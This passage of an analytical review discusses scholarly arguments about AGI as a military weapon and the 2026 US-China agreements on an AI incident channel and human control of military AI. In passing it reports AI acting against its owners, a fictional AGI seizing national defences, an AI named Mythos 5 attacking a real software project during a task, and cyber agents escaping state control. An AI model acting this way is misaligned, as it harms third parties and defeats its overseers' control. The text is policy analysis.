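Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AGI within about a decade and considers it the ultimate asymmetric weapon. Zweibelson argues that a state that lost the race could never regain military parity, because nuclear and conventional weapons might not deter a rival with AGI. AGI could also act against its owners, whereas a nuclear weapon does only what people designed it to do. The article, published by Marine Corps University Press, opens with a fictional war in 2030 in which an American AGI takes control of US defences, a Chinese AGI responds within twelve hours, and the two destroy each other along with most modern technology.

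Zweibelson points out that believing AGI would be decisive could be dangerous before AGI exists. A state that thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage may consider a nuclear strike while it still has the chance, even if AGI would not actually be decisive.

In the example above, raising the value of a lead from 5 points to 50 means that a state would keep racing until it thought its own racing added 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Repeated play would also no longer encourage restraint, because a permanent winner has no later punishment to fear. But Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to win the race while also arguing that people couldn't control the result, which would make winning of doubtful value. The article also claims that no defence against AGI is possible, but doesn't show this. A lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improved itself at a runaway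 pace, but a slower pace would give rivals time to catch up.

*AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". Lindsay, a security scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses "AGI" to mean a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. Lindsay notes that AI companies, defence contractors and military buyers all benefit from exaggerated hopes and fears. Lindsay also accuses writers on AGI of contradicting themselves, for example by predicting both order and chaos, and contradictory premises can be used to support any conclusion.

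Lindsay's deeper objection is that machines don't care about anything. Military decisions involve observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can help collect data and automate weapons, but Lindsay thinks people still have to supply the goals and values that guide all four steps. Lindsay therefore worries more about familiar problems, such as leaders trusting AI too much, starting wars they expect to win quickly, or neglecting their staff's skills.

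The warning about incentives is useful, but people who profit from a forecast can still be right. Lindsay admits that a short essay can't do justice to the philosophical questions, so "approximately zero" is too confident, and AI's progress in 2026 makes it look more so. An AI can also be dangerous without caring about anything. Mythos 5, for example, attacked a real software project while pursuing a task people had given it.

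Dubber and Lazar's argument holds even if Lindsay is right about AGI, because the agents they describe don't require AGI. Lindsay's everyday worries support their argument, because a government that overestimates its software is more likely to release an agent it can't recall.

### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the most at stake, have begun to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published their commitments. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The document doesn't define an incident or mention human control of AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude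 a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The White House's wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still used "AI". The difference could matter if one side later argued that a commitment covered only the most advanced systems.

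Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), so cooperation that relies on shared fear has a poor basis.

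The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The evidence for this agreement is his spoken account. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is broader than a rule about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

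Bessent's descriptions differ in scope. In one sentence he referred to "any military decisions", but later only to launching a "major military operation". The narrower version might not cover an agent that quietly spread through foreign networks for months. Even if it did, an officer's approval of the launch would count as human involvement, although the agent might act outside anyone's control afterwards. A dead hand that launched its own attack would clearly break the rule, but without verification the other side might not know the system existed.

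The incident channel could be useful even without much trust. If a state lost control of a cyber agent, it could warn its rival that the attacks weren't deliberate and help defenders find the agent. But it would have to admit to building the weapon and reveal some of how it worked, and the rival would have to believe that the loss of control was real.
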